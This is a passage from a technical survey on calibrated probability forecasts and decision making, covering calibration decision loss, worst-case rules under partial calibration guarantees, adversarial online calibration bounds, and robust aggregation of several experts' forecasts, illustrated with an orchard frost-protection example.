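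Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced, is the largest average gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could get from corrected forecasts. It equals the largest swap regret over all decisions with such payoffs, because these include decisions with a separate action for every forecast, where replacing actions has the same effect as reinterpreting forecasts. In the example with 0.25 and 0.75, a user who names a number and loses its squared distance from the outcome would gain 0.0625 per round from correction, so the calibration decision loss is at least 0.0625.

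A forecaster who learns each outcome after forecasting can keep all these errors small by randomising, even on an adversarial sequence, but the rates differ from one error to another.

| What the forecaster keeps small | What no user can then gain much from | Total over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | Switching to one fixed action | about √T |
| Calibration decision loss | Choosing a new action for each forecast | at most order √T log T |
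| Calibration error | Choosing a new action for each forecast | between about T^0.544 and slightly below T^(2/3) |

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) reports a lower bound on calibration error that applies to every forecaster. Regret from acting on the forecasts can still grow more slowly than calibration error, because many small errors occur in forecasts far from the threshold at which a given user acts and add nothing to that user's regret.

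Users with smooth losses can get regret of order log T by following the running average of past outcomes. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier methods gave even these users regret of order √T. It presents a method that gives them log T while keeping everyone else at √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

Nobody can reliably estimate calibration decision loss from a finite sample. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast appears twice in any sample, so someone looking back can match each forecast to the single outcome that followed it. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true loss is zero. Their remedy is for users to round forecasts before acting on them. *Efficient Calibration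 for Decision Making* (2025) instead restricts how one may reinterpret the forecasts.

### Acting on a partial guarantee

Full calibration is hard to achieve, especially when a forecast covers many possible outcomes, because the data required grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues work out what a cautious user should do when the forecaster guarantees something weaker.

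A partial calibration guarantee can be described as a list of conditions. Each condition assigns a weight to every forecast and requires the weighted forecast errors to average zero. If the weight is always 1, the forecasts must be right on average. If the weight is 1 for forecasts within some range and 0 for the rest, the forecasts in that range must be right on average. Requiring the condition for every weighting gives full calibration.

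Each candidate for the truth assigns a true frequency to every forecast and satisfies all the conditions. The set of candidates always includes the one in which every forecast is exactly right. For each map from forecasts to actions, the user finds the lowest expected payoff across the candidates, then picks the map whose lowest payoff is highest. Under full calibration, the only candidate is the one in which every forecast is right, so this worst-case rule is best response. The rule ignores the forecasts and plays the safest action when there are no conditions.

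Suppose the grower knows only that the three-level forecasts are right on average across all nights, so that 67 frosts will occur in 1,000 nights. The trigger at 0.1 could then cost 7,700, because all 67 frosts might fall on the 900 unprotected nights. Never protecting costs 6,700 whichever nights the frosts fall on, and no other map from forecasts to actions guarantees a lower cost. The rule that minimizes the worst-case cost treats every forecast as 0.067, because differences in frost frequency between forecast levels can only help a grower who responds to them, and so the worst case is the same frequency at every level.

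For any finite list of conditions, the rule has two steps. Let V(x) be the payoff of someone who knows that the true frequency is x and responds to it. At a forecast of p, the user first finds the frequency x that minimises

V(x) + x × [λ₁h₁(p) + … + λₖhₖ(p)],

where the h's are the weights in the k conditions and the λ's are multipliers that act as prices, making it costly for the imagined worst case to break a condition. The user then plays the best response to that x. The multipliers come from a separate optimisation that standard methods solve quickly. The worst-case rule is thus always a best response, though usually to a more pessimistic number than the forecast.

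If the forecasts are right on average within each of several ranges, the pessimistic number for each range is the average forecast in it. The user therefore responds to that average and ignores differences between forecasts in the same range.

### Right on average above and below the trigger

Kiyani and colleagues found that the worst-case rule becomes best response all at once, rather than gradually as more conditions are placed on the forecasts. The forecasts need only satisfy decision calibration, which means that they are right on average within each set of rounds that leads to the same action.

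For a trigger, this means that the number of events must equal the sum of the forecasts both among the rounds with forecasts below the trigger and among those above it. In the orchard, the 900 unprotected nights must have 27 frosts, and the 100 protected nights must have 40. The trigger's cost is then 2,700 + 1,000 = 3,700, however the 27 frosts divide between the nights forecast at 0.02 and those forecast at 0.05.

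The proof that best response is worst-case optimal has two parts:

1. Best response earns the same under every candidate. Within a set of rounds with the same action, the expected payoff depends only on the average frequency, and decision calibration fixes that average. So best response always earns what it would if every forecast were exactly right.
2. Any other map does no better in its own worst case. If every forecast is exactly right, which is one of the candidates, the other map earns no more than best response. Its worst case can only be equal or lower.

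Adding more conditions doesn't change the conclusion, because the averages remain fixed and the forecasts could still all be exactly right.

Calculating the cost of 3,700 without seeing outcomes doesn't require exact calibration either. The forecasts only have to give the right total number of frosts on unprotected nights, because protection costs the same whether or not frost comes. The condition above the trigger instead ensures that protecting is the right choice on those nights as a group.

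A decision rule can be optimal in the worst case and still have regret. In Hu and Wu's example, the forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 are decision-calibrated for the grower, because both are above the trigger and the average forecast matches the frost frequency of 0.5. The grower still pays 5 more per night than someone who knows that frost never follows a forecast of 0.25. But a grower who never sees outcomes can't know this, and leaving the orchard unprotected at 0.25 would be costly if that forecast were accurate.

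The guarantee is also specific to the decision. Moving the trigger changes which rounds are averaged together, so forecasts that suit one user may mislead another. A forecaster can satisfy the conditions for several users at once, and each of them can then safely use best response. But a forecaster who has to serve every possible trigger must be fully calibrated. If the averages are right on both sides of every trigger, comparing two neighbouring triggers isolates the rounds with a single forecast value, and the average must be right on those rounds too.

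Small violations of the conditions do limited harm. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if each condition holds to within ε, averaged over all rounds, best response falls short of the worst-case optimum by at most mLε per round. Here m is the number of actions and L is the most that any action's payoff can change as the frequency goes from 0 to 1. For the grower, m = 2 and L = 100. If the number of frosts on either side of the trigger can differ from the forecast total by up to 5 over 1,000 nights, ε is 0.005 and the bound is 1 per night. The actual shortfall is at most 0.5 per night, because errors on protected nights do not add to it.

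The same averages control swap regret. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, used this to give every user low swap regret without full calibration. The advantage is greatest when the forecast covers several quantities. For d quantities and users with at most k actions, Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, reduced total swap regret to about √(kT) when d = 2 and d√(kT) in general. The best earlier bounds grew as T^(5/8) for two quantities and T^(2/3) for more, and the T^(2/3) bound also required users' responses to change less abruptly with the forecast than best responses do.

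### What caution costs in practice

Kiyani and colleagues tested their worst-case rule on two public datasets. The rule relied only on a guarantee weaker than decision calibration, namely that forecast errors average zero when weighted by the forecast itself. A neural network with a linear last layer meets this guarantee without any extra step if it is fully trained to minimise squared error, which is a common training method.

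The first dataset records daily bike rentals, along with the weather and calendar. The network predicts the number of riders, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the user sets capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times a nominal level. The payoff is 0.9 × capacity × riders, minus a cost of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10. The second dataset contains house values in California, and the user invests at a level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, with costs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. Both experiments used 60 percent of the data for training, 20 percent for setting up the worst-case rule and 20 percent for testing.

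The table gives average payoffs for the robust (worst-case) rule and for plain best response, called the plug-in rule, on ordinary test data and on two altered versions. In one version the outcomes are changed to hurt the plug-in rule as much as the guarantee allows, and in the other the same is done to the robust rule.

| Data | Rule | Ordinary data | Plug-in rule's worst case | Robust rule's worst case |
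|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Plug-in | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| Bike sharing | Robust | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| Housing | Plug-in | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Housing | Robust | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

On ordinary data, the robust rule's payoff is about 2 percent lower than the plug-in rule's for bikes and 4 percent lower for housing. In the plug-in rule's worst case, the robust rule's payoff is about 5 and 7 percent higher. For someone who expects either ordinary conditions or that worst case, the robust rule has the higher average payoff only if the worst case has a probability above 37 percent for bikes or 45 percent for housing. The researchers constructed the bad cases, so the experiment shows how much protection the rule can provide but not how often a user would need it.

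The housing task has only two useful actions, because with the stated costs the highest investment level would beat the middle one only at a house value above 1.11, which is above the top of the scale. The better of the two actions changes at a value of 0.222. By Kiyani and colleagues' theorem, a forecaster who was right on average on each side of that value would have made the robust rule unnecessary.

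## Can forecasts stay calibrated when the world is adversarial or changing?

Forecasts can stay calibrated if the forecaster can randomise and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The calibration error per round then shrinks towards zero on every sequence of events, even one that an opponent designs. In this section, calibration error means the sum, over all forecast values, of the gap between the actual number of events and the number the forecasts implied.

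### Why a predictable forecaster loses

An opponent who knows a deterministic forecaster's procedure can compute each forecast in advance from what has happened so far. The opponent can then act like the agent described earlier who sees each forecast first, and make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half. All the errors at a given forecast value are in the same direction and are at least one half each, so they can't cancel, and their sizes add up to at least T/2 after T rounds. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, trace this impossibility result to Dawid and Oakes in the 1980s.

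For example, suppose a forecaster announces 0.5 in the first round and from then on announces the share of past rounds in which the event occurred. The opponent plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. In odd rounds the forecast is 0.5 and the event does not occur. In even rounds the forecast is lower (0, then 1/3, then 2/5) and the event occurs. After 1,000 rounds the calibration error is about 502.

This can be expensive for someone who trusts the forecasts. The grower who pays 50 a night for protection, and protects whenever the forecast is 0.5 or above, would cover the orchard on all 500 mild nights and none of the 500 frosty ones, for a total cost of 75,000. Protecting every night would have cost 50,000.

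### Hiding the last digit

Randomising forecasts defeats this opponent, provided the opponent must choose the outcome before the forecaster draws one. The opponent may know everything else, including the procedure, the full history and the probabilities for the current draw.

Foster and Hart give a procedure simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster uses an evenly spaced grid of forecasts and records a gap for each one, which is positive if events have happened more often than forecast and negative if they have happened less often. If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap and the upper with a negative one, and picks between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. Such a pair always exists because the gap can't be negative at a forecast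 of 0 or positive at a forecast of 1.

Suppose the forecast 0.3 has had 2 events too many and the forecast 0.4 has had 1 too few. The forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3. To see whether the record gets better or worse, multiply the change in each gap by the gap itself, so that a positive result means the gap is growing:

- If the event occurs, the expected result is 1/3 × 2 × 0.7 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.067.
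- If it does not, the expected result is −1/3 × 2 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.067.

The opponent's choice makes no difference. The small increase that remains is proportional to the distance between the two forecasts, so a finer grid reduces it. In a variant that uses average gaps instead of totals, the long-run error per round is at most half the grid spacing.

The forecaster therefore needs very little secrecy. An earlier procedure, in Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999), also chooses at random between two nearly equal forecasts, and Foster remarks that the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

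### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Foster and Vohra were the first to prove that randomising is enough to keep forecasts calibrated. They wrote up the result in 1991 but did not publish it until 1998. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that journals repeatedly rejected it without review, saying it "cannot be true".

Hart's own proof, which dates from 1995, starts with an easier problem. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, and so knew the probability of the event in each round. The forecaster could announce that probability, rounded to the nearest of N grid values. Two kinds of error would remain:

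1. Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which adds at most T/(2N) in total.
2. Chance makes the number of events differ from its expected value. Over n rounds this difference is typically at most √n/2. If the rounds are spread evenly over the N values, the differences add up to at most √(NT)/2, and an uneven spread gives less.

A finer grid reduces the first error and increases the second. The two errors are equal when N is T^(1/3), and their total is then at most T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the forecaster would use 100 values, and each kind of error would contribute at most 5,000.

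The forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy, but doesn't need to, because of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. The theorem implies that, in a finite two-player game, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's randomised strategies also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart's argument shows only that this strategy exists, but other researchers have built explicit procedures that achieve the same rate.

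An expected error of 10,000 over a million rounds is 0.01 per round. By the bound in the previous section, the original grower, whose trigger is 0.1, then has an expected regret of at most 1 per night. Over 1,000 rounds, the guarantee only limits the expected error to 0.1 per round, which allows an expected regret of up to 10 per night. Protection costs the same amount, so the guarantee has no practical use for this grower over a few seasons.

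If a fixed rounding error is acceptable, the remaining calibration error per round can fall as 1/√T over T rounds. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

### The sign-preservation game

For two decades, nobody knew whether total error could be made to grow more slowly than T^(2/3). The only lower bound was √T, which comes from fair coin tosses. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for each of a million tosses will typically be off by about 400 heads. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, raised the lower bound by turning the problem into a board game.

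The board is a row of empty cells. In each round, one player, the pointer, chooses an empty cell. The other, the labeller, may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, and must then write a plus or a minus in the chosen cell. The pointer wants many signs to remain, and the labeller wants few.

Each cell stands for a range of probabilities. The pointer represents the opponent, who sets the chance of the event within the chosen range for a stretch of rounds. The labeller represents the forecaster. A plus means that events have happened more often than forecast in that range, and a minus means less often.

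Erasing a sign corresponds to cancelling an old calibration error. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts of 0.3 were followed by 330 events, 30 too many. If the opponent lowers the chance of the event to 0.2, the forecaster can announce 0.3 for another 300 rounds and expect 60 events, which brings the expected total at 0.3 to 390 events in 1,300 rounds, exactly 30 percent. If the opponent raised the chance to 0.4 instead, announcing 0.3 would increase the excess. A plus can therefore disappear only when the pointer moves to its left.

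The pointer can use this rule to protect signs. On a row of seven cells, the pointer starts in the middle, then moves right after a plus and left after a minus, halving the remaining stretch each time. The labeller can't erase any of the signs, so all three survive. But the same tactic saves only 10 signs on a row of 1,023 cells, so the pointer needs a better one to force a large calibration error.

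In Qiao and Valiant's version, the pointer can use each cell only once. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, let the pointer reuse cells that the labeller has emptied, and showed that both lower and upper bounds for this game imply bounds for calibration. If the pointer could always preserve a constant fraction of n signs on n cells, the best achievable calibration error would be of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If the labeller can keep the number of preserved signs to order n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, a forecaster can achieve an error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

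Dagan and colleagues found such a strategy for the labeller. It divides the row in half and repeats this within each half. When the pointer has made many moves on the left and then crosses to the right, the labeller can erase every minus on the left, which lets it write more minuses and fewer pluses on the right. Each halving saves a constant fraction, and these savings compound to give a positive ε, whose value Dagan and colleagues did not calculate.

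### The rates today

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. Its strategy for the labeller is simpler and leaves about n^0.966 signs after n rounds on n cells, so ε is about 0.034. With the earlier conversion to calibration error, the exponent would be about 0.6648. A tighter conversion lowers it to 0.662942288.

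| Year | Bound on total calibration error | Value at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Long known | At least order T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | At least order T^0.528 | 1,472 |
| 2024 | At least order T^0.54389 | 1,834 |
| 2026 | At most order T^0.662942288 | 9,498 |
| 1998 | At most order T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it compares only the exponents. The new upper bound is 5 percent below the old one at a million rounds and 10 percent below it at a trillion. The improvement matters to theorists because it shows that the exponent can be lower than 2/3, but it changes little for anyone using forecasts. The true exponent could be anywhere between 0.54389 and 0.662942288.

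Dagan and colleagues' proof also relied on the minimax theorem, so it didn't provide a way to compute the forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) presents an algorithm for computing them. It replaces the unknown probability of the event with an estimate and uses the observed outcomes to correct for the estimate's errors. The algorithm counts as efficient in theory because its running time is polynomial in T, growing as T^(7/2) log T. A million rounds would take about 2 × 10^22 steps, or more than seven months at 10^15 steps per second.

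### Pooling neighbouring forecasts

An opponent can beat a deterministic forecaster because calibration error is computed separately for each forecast value, even for values as close as 0.5 and 0.499. In the alternating example, nearly all the forecasts are close to 0.5 and the event occurs in half the rounds, so pooling the forecasts would show almost no error. Smooth calibration error formalises this pooling by giving nearby forecasts similar weights, and a deterministic forecaster can keep it small.

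Earlier work had placed the best possible smooth calibration error between T^(1/3) and √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proved that it is of order √T, with proof ideas partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. (The paper still cites T^0.54389 as the best lower bound for ordinary calibration error.) Coin tosses don't force an error this large, because the forecaster can shade later forecasts slightly to cancel earlier misses. Ji and Gu's opponent makes this shading create new errors. When there have been more events than forecast, the opponent makes the event more likely, so the forecaster can catch up only by announcing even higher probabilities, which are themselves too high. If the cumulative miss reaches √T/3 anyway, the opponent repeats the same outcome until the end so that the forecaster can't undo it.

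Ji and Gu cite a deterministic procedure whose forecasts are always close to a perfectly calibrated sequence. The total change needed to reach that sequence is at most 2√T + 1 over T rounds, or 2,001 over a million rounds.

Foster and Hart argue that pooling loses nothing useful to a user whose response changes gradually with the forecast. In the alternating example, a grower who protected with probability one half whenever the forecast was near 0.5 would pay about 50,000, the same as for protecting every night, while the grower with the sharp trigger pays 75,000. So the weaker guarantee protects only users who are willing to replace a sharp trigger with a gradual response.

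In return, the forecaster no longer needs to keep its forecasts secret. Marx and Kuleshov (2024) prove in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* that a broad family of smoothed calibration errors can be kept to order 1/√T per round even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. This matters for published forecasts because people can react to them.

### When the world drifts

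Most environments are neither fixed nor hostile. If the event's probability never changes, the forecaster can announce the average of past outcomes and update it only after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The forecaster then uses about 20 different forecasts in a million rounds, and the calibration error over T rounds is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the procedure is deterministic, so an opponent can predict each forecast and choose outcomes that make the forecasts miscalibrated.

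Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, study forecasters who do nearly as well as this in a stable world and still have a guarantee in a hostile one. They measure change in two ways. Let q be the probability of the event in a given round. C is the total distance of the q's from their median, added up over all rounds. W is the number of segments into which the horizon divides if q is constant within each segment. Apart from logarithmic factors, the calibration error is at most the smaller of

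√T + (TC)^(1/3) and √(WT).

The forecaster doesn't need to know C or W in advance. The table gives the values of both expressions for a million rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Probability of the event | C | W | √T + (TC)^(1/3) | √(WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 for the first half, then 0.15 | 50,000 | 2 | 4,684 | 1,414 |
| Rising steadily from 0.05 to 0.06 | 2,500 | 1,000,000 | 2,357 | 1,000,000 |
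| 0.05, but 0.55 in 1,000 scattered rounds | 500 | 2,001 | 1,794 | 44,733 |
| Alternating between 0 and 1 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,937 | 1,000,000 |

W gives the better bound when changes are large but rare, and C does when they are small or brief. The last row is the sequence on which the running average failed. Its pattern is easy to spot, but C and W are both as large as they can be because they measure how much the probability moves, not how hard it is to predict.

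Stability helps because the forecaster can use fewer distinct forecasts, which reduces the chance error, as a coarser grid did in Hart's proof. When C is small, the probability is usually close to its median, so the forecaster can make most forecasts from a few values near the median. One of Liu and colleagues' algorithms restarts at intervals and each time places its grid values more densely around the level that past outcomes suggest.

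Forecasts can have a low calibration error under drift without following the drift. In the second row of the table, a forecaster who said 0.10 in every round would be calibrated over the full horizon, but the forecast would be too high in the first half and too low in the second. If these rounds were nights in the orchard, the original grower would pay an average of 10 per night with this forecast, whether or not they protected, and 7.5 with forecasts that followed the change.

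### Every one of these forecasters sees outcomes

All these procedures work by correcting past errors. In the simplest case that Perdomo and Recht describe, the forecaster repeats the previous outcome, and the average forecast is within 1/T of the event's actual frequency. Foster and Hart's forecaster needs the number of events at each grid value, and the algorithms from Zhang and from Liu and colleagues also receive each outcome before the next round.

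A forecaster that never sees outcomes can't be calibrated in every world, even if it randomises. In the earlier pair of worlds, which look the same to the forecaster, the calibration error is the sum of the forecasts p if the event never occurs and the sum of 1 − p if it always does. The two expected errors add up to T, the number of rounds, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, which is as bad as the deterministic forecaster's error.

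A decision maker who sees only forecasts therefore can't calibrate them. Calibration can come from a forecaster who sees the outcomes, such as a weather service with thermometers near the orchard. Where nobody sees the outcomes, as with loan applicants whom a bank rejects, the decision maker has to assume that the forecasts are calibrated.

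## Which benchmark suits a rule that sees only forecasts?

Even when a decision maker must assume without checking that forecasters are calibrated, several forecasters together can reveal more than the best of them does alone. A benchmark that follows a single forecaster may therefore be too easy to beat, while one that assumes knowledge of the forecasters' private information may be impossible to reach. The robust max-min benchmark of Guo and colleagues lies between the two.

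### Two forecasts of one third and no rain

Guo and colleagues' main example has two calibrated experts who always forecast either 1/3 or 2/3. In a 90-day version, a, b and c stand for the unknown numbers of rainy days.

| Days | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | a |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | b |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | c |

Expert 1 forecasts 2/3 only on the last 30 days, so calibration requires c = 20. Expert 2 forecasts 2/3 only on the first 30, so a = 20. Expert 1 forecasts 1/3 on the first 60 days, so a + b = 20 and b = 0. Expert 2's forecasts of 1/3 require b + c = 20, which also gives b = 0. The chance of rain is therefore 2/3 in the first 30 days, 0 in the next 30 and 2/3 in the last 30, although neither expert forecast 0.

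Expert 1 can't tell the first 30 days from the middle 30, and Expert 2 can't tell the middle 30 from the last 30, so each correctly forecasts the average, 1/3, for the 60 days it can't tell apart. Someone who sees both forecasts can separate the three periods.

Suppose the decision maker scores 1 for preparing on a rainy day or not preparing on a dry one, so preparing is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 1/2. Following either expert alone gives 60 correct decisions. Using both forecasts, the decision maker prepares only in the first and last periods and gets 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 right.

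Averaging the forecasts would miss this. The average is 1/2 on 60 days, 40 of them rainy, and 1/3 on 30 days, all dry. So the average is miscalibrated even though both experts are calibrated. Guo and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that weighted averages of calibrated forecasts are generally miscalibrated.

If these were frost forecasts, a grower with a trigger at 0.1 who followed either expert alone would protect the orchard on all 90 nights and pay 900. Using both forecasts, the grower could leave it unprotected on the middle 30 nights and pay 600. There is no frost on those nights, although each expert's forecast reaches the trigger.

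### When calibration leaves the answer open

The rain example is unusual because the calibration equations have only one solution. Two experts with two possible forecasts each can produce four profiles, each with its own unknown, but their calibration gives three independent equations, so one number stays undetermined. The five forecasters in the earlier example can produce 161,051 profiles, but their calibration gives at most 55 equations.

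The robust max-min benchmark deals with the remaining uncertainty by assuming the worst, as Rustichini's benchmark does. Let P(e) be the share of rounds with profile e, and let ρ(e) be the share of those rounds in which the event occurs. The benchmark takes P as known and ρ as unknown. A rule x specifies a mix of actions x(e) for each profile, and u(x(e), 1) and u(x(e), 0) are the expected payoffs of that mix with and without the event. The benchmark is

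max over x, min over ρ, of T × Σ P(e) × [ρ(e) u(x(e), 1) + (1 − ρ(e)) u(x(e), 0)].

The minimum covers every ρ with values between 0 and 1 that makes all the experts calibrated. For an expert who sometimes forecasts v, this means

Σ P(e) ρ(e) = v × Σ P(e),

where both sums run over the profiles in which that expert says v. If calibration can be off by up to ε, the two sides can differ by up to ε × Σ P(e).

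These formulas depend only on how often each profile occurs, so reordering the rounds doesn't change the benchmark. Guo and colleagues also prove that a rule gains nothing by coordinating its random choices across profiles, because its expected payoff depends only on how often it uses each action at each profile.

If no ρ satisfies the conditions, at least one expert is miscalibrated. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) studies which joint patterns of forecasts are possible when every expert is calibrated. Each expert's average forecast must equal the overall frequency of the event, so all calibrated experts must have the same average. In the rain example, both averages are 4/9. Equal averages are not enough, though. If one expert forecasts 0 whenever the other forecasts 1, and they swap roles halfway through, both average 1/2 but they cannot both be calibrated.

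### From a worst case to a linear program

The calibration conditions are linear, because they only add up multiples of the unknown values of ρ. For a fixed rule, the payoff is linear in ρ as well. Finding the worst case is therefore a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The complication is that the decision maker wants to maximise, over all rules, a number that is itself a minimum. Duality gets around this by replacing the minimisation with an equivalent maximisation:

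1. Start with what the rule would earn if the event never occurred. Each event at profile e then changes the total by g(e) = u(x(e), 1) − u(x(e), 0).
2. Assign a price, positive or negative, to each forecast value of each expert, so that the prices of the forecasts in any profile e add up to at most g(e).
3. Calibration fixes how many events follow each forecast value. Multiply each of these numbers by its price and add the results. Every event changes the payoff by at least the sum of the prices at its profile, so the total is a lower bound on the change in payoff, whatever the true ρ.

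The full version has one more dual variable per profile, which is never positive and comes from the constraint that events can't outnumber rounds. Strong duality implies that the highest lower bound of this kind equals the worst case. The decision maker can therefore choose the rule and the dual variables together in a single maximisation, which is again a linear program.

With m profiles, d actions and r forecast values counted across all experts, this program has md + m + 2r variables and md + 3m + 2r constraints. For two actions and two experts with two possible forecasts each, it has 20 variables and 28 constraints. For the five experts who round to the nearest 10 percent, it has 483,263 variables, and ten such experts could produce about 26 billion profiles. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of profiles, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of experts.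 The task is easier in hindsight, because profiles that never occurred drop out and 1,000 rounds can contain at most 1,000 different profiles.

### Between the best expert and the Bayesian

Guo and colleagues compare their benchmark with two others. One is the best-single-expert benchmark, the highest payoff from any map that turns one expert's forecasts into actions, with both the expert and the map chosen in hindsight. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the robust benchmark is at least as high, because a rule can always ignore all experts but one. Calibration then determines the rule's payoff, as in the orchard example.

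With a calibration error of up to ε, two consistent cases can differ by up to 2ε in how often the event follows a given forecast. If payoffs lie between −U and U, this changes the payoff by up to 4εU per round. The robust benchmark can therefore be lower than the best-single-expert benchmark by at most 4εUT. For the orchard, with ε = 0.01 and U = 100, this allows a gap of 4 per night, which is more than the trigger's whole cost of 3.7 in the first example. (The grower's losses range only from 0 to 100, so the gap is really at most 2.)

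The Bayesian benchmark is the payoff of someone who knows the base rate and how each expert's information depends on the outcome. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the experts' signals are independent given the outcome. With two experts, the odds of the event are then the product of their odds divided by the base-rate odds. In the paper's example, the base rate of rain is 30 percent and two independent experts both say 50 percent. The correct combined forecast is 70 percent, because each expert has a separate reason for going above 30 percent.

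The robust benchmark can't exceed the Bayesian one. The true frequencies are among the cases consistent with calibration, so a rule's worst-case payoff is at most its payoff under those frequencies. That payoff is at most the Bayesian's, because the Bayesian responds optimally to the true frequencies.

### When the Bayesian rule takes a risk

A second example from Guo and colleagues shows that the robust benchmark can be strictly lower. Action 1 earns 1 if the event does not occur, action 2 earns 3 if it does, and each earns 0 otherwise, so action 2 is better when the event's probability is above 1/4. The base rate is 1/2. Expert 1 forecasts 1/3 or 2/3, Expert 2 forecasts 1/6 or 3/4, and their signals are independent given the outcome. The table gives the expected numbers for 42 rounds.

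| Profile | Rounds | Events if signals are independent | Events consistent with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/6) | 11 | 1 | k |
| (1/3, 3/4) | 10 | 6 | 7 − k |
| (2/3, 1/6) | 7 | 2 | 3 − k |
| (2/3, 3/4) | 14 | 12 | 11 + k |

The last column follows from calibration. Expert 1 forecasts 1/3 in 21 rounds, which must contain 7 events, so the first two rows add up to 7. Expert 2 forecasts 1/6 in 18 rounds, which must contain 3 events, so the first and third rows add up to 3. The total of 21 events gives the last row. No count can be negative or exceed its number of rounds, so k lies between 0 and 3. k needn't be a whole number, because the same proportions can hold over a longer horizon.

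The Bayesian knows that k = 1. The best rule is then action 1 at the first profile and action 2 at the other three, for a total of 10 + 18 + 6 + 36 = 70. For other values of k, the same rule earns

(11 − k) + 3(7 − k) + 3(3 − k) + 3(11 + k) = 74 − 4k,

which falls to 62 at k = 3.

At the profile (2/3, 1/6), the Bayesian's chance is 2/7, only slightly above 1/4, so action 2 is barely the better choice. Switching to action 1 there changes the payoff from 9 − 3k to 4 + k. The total is then 69 for every value of k, so the switch lowers the total by 1 if the Bayesian is right and raises the worst case by 7.

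No rule can guarantee a total of more than 69, because if k = 1.25, the two actions earn the same 5.25 at (2/3, 1/6), and even someone who knew all four counts could earn only 69. The robust benchmark is therefore 69/42, or 23/14, per round, compared with 70/42, or 5/3, for the Bayesian.

The robust rule ignores Expert 1 and follows Expert 2, taking action 1 when Expert 2 forecasts 1/6 and action 2 when Expert 2 forecasts 3/4. The dual variables in the linear program confirm this. They are −1 for Expert 2's forecast of 1/6, 3 for its forecast of 3/4, and 0 for both of Expert 1's forecasts. The rule would earn 18 if no events occurred. Each of the 3 events after forecasts of 1/6 subtracts 1, and each of the 18 events after forecasts of 3/4 adds 3, for a total of 69.

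| Benchmark | Rain example, 90 rounds | Second example, 42 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 60 | 69 |
| Robust max-min | 70 | 69 |
| True chance known for every profile | 70 | 70 |

The value of a second expert therefore depends on the pattern of forecasts. In the rain example, calibration alone guarantees the full gain available to someone who knew the true chances. In the second example, calibration guarantees none of the extra gain, because we can't rule out from the data that Expert 1 misleads at exactly the profile where that forecast would change the decision.

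### Aggregating a single set of forecasts

An older line of research also studies how to combine forecasts in the worst case, but without a history of earlier forecasts. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) consider an aggregator who must combine one set of forecasts into a single probability without knowing the base rate or how the experts got their information. The benchmark is an omniscient expert who knows both and sees every expert's private signal.

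The aggregator's loss is the squared difference between the combined forecast and the outcome. The shortfall is the aggregator's expected loss minus the omniscient expert's, which equals the expected squared difference between their forecasts. The aim is to minimize the largest possible shortfall. Averaging two forecasts does poorly by this standard. If one expert knows the outcome and the other knows only that the base rate is 1/2, the average is always 1/4 away from the outcome, so the shortfall is 1/16, or 0.0625.

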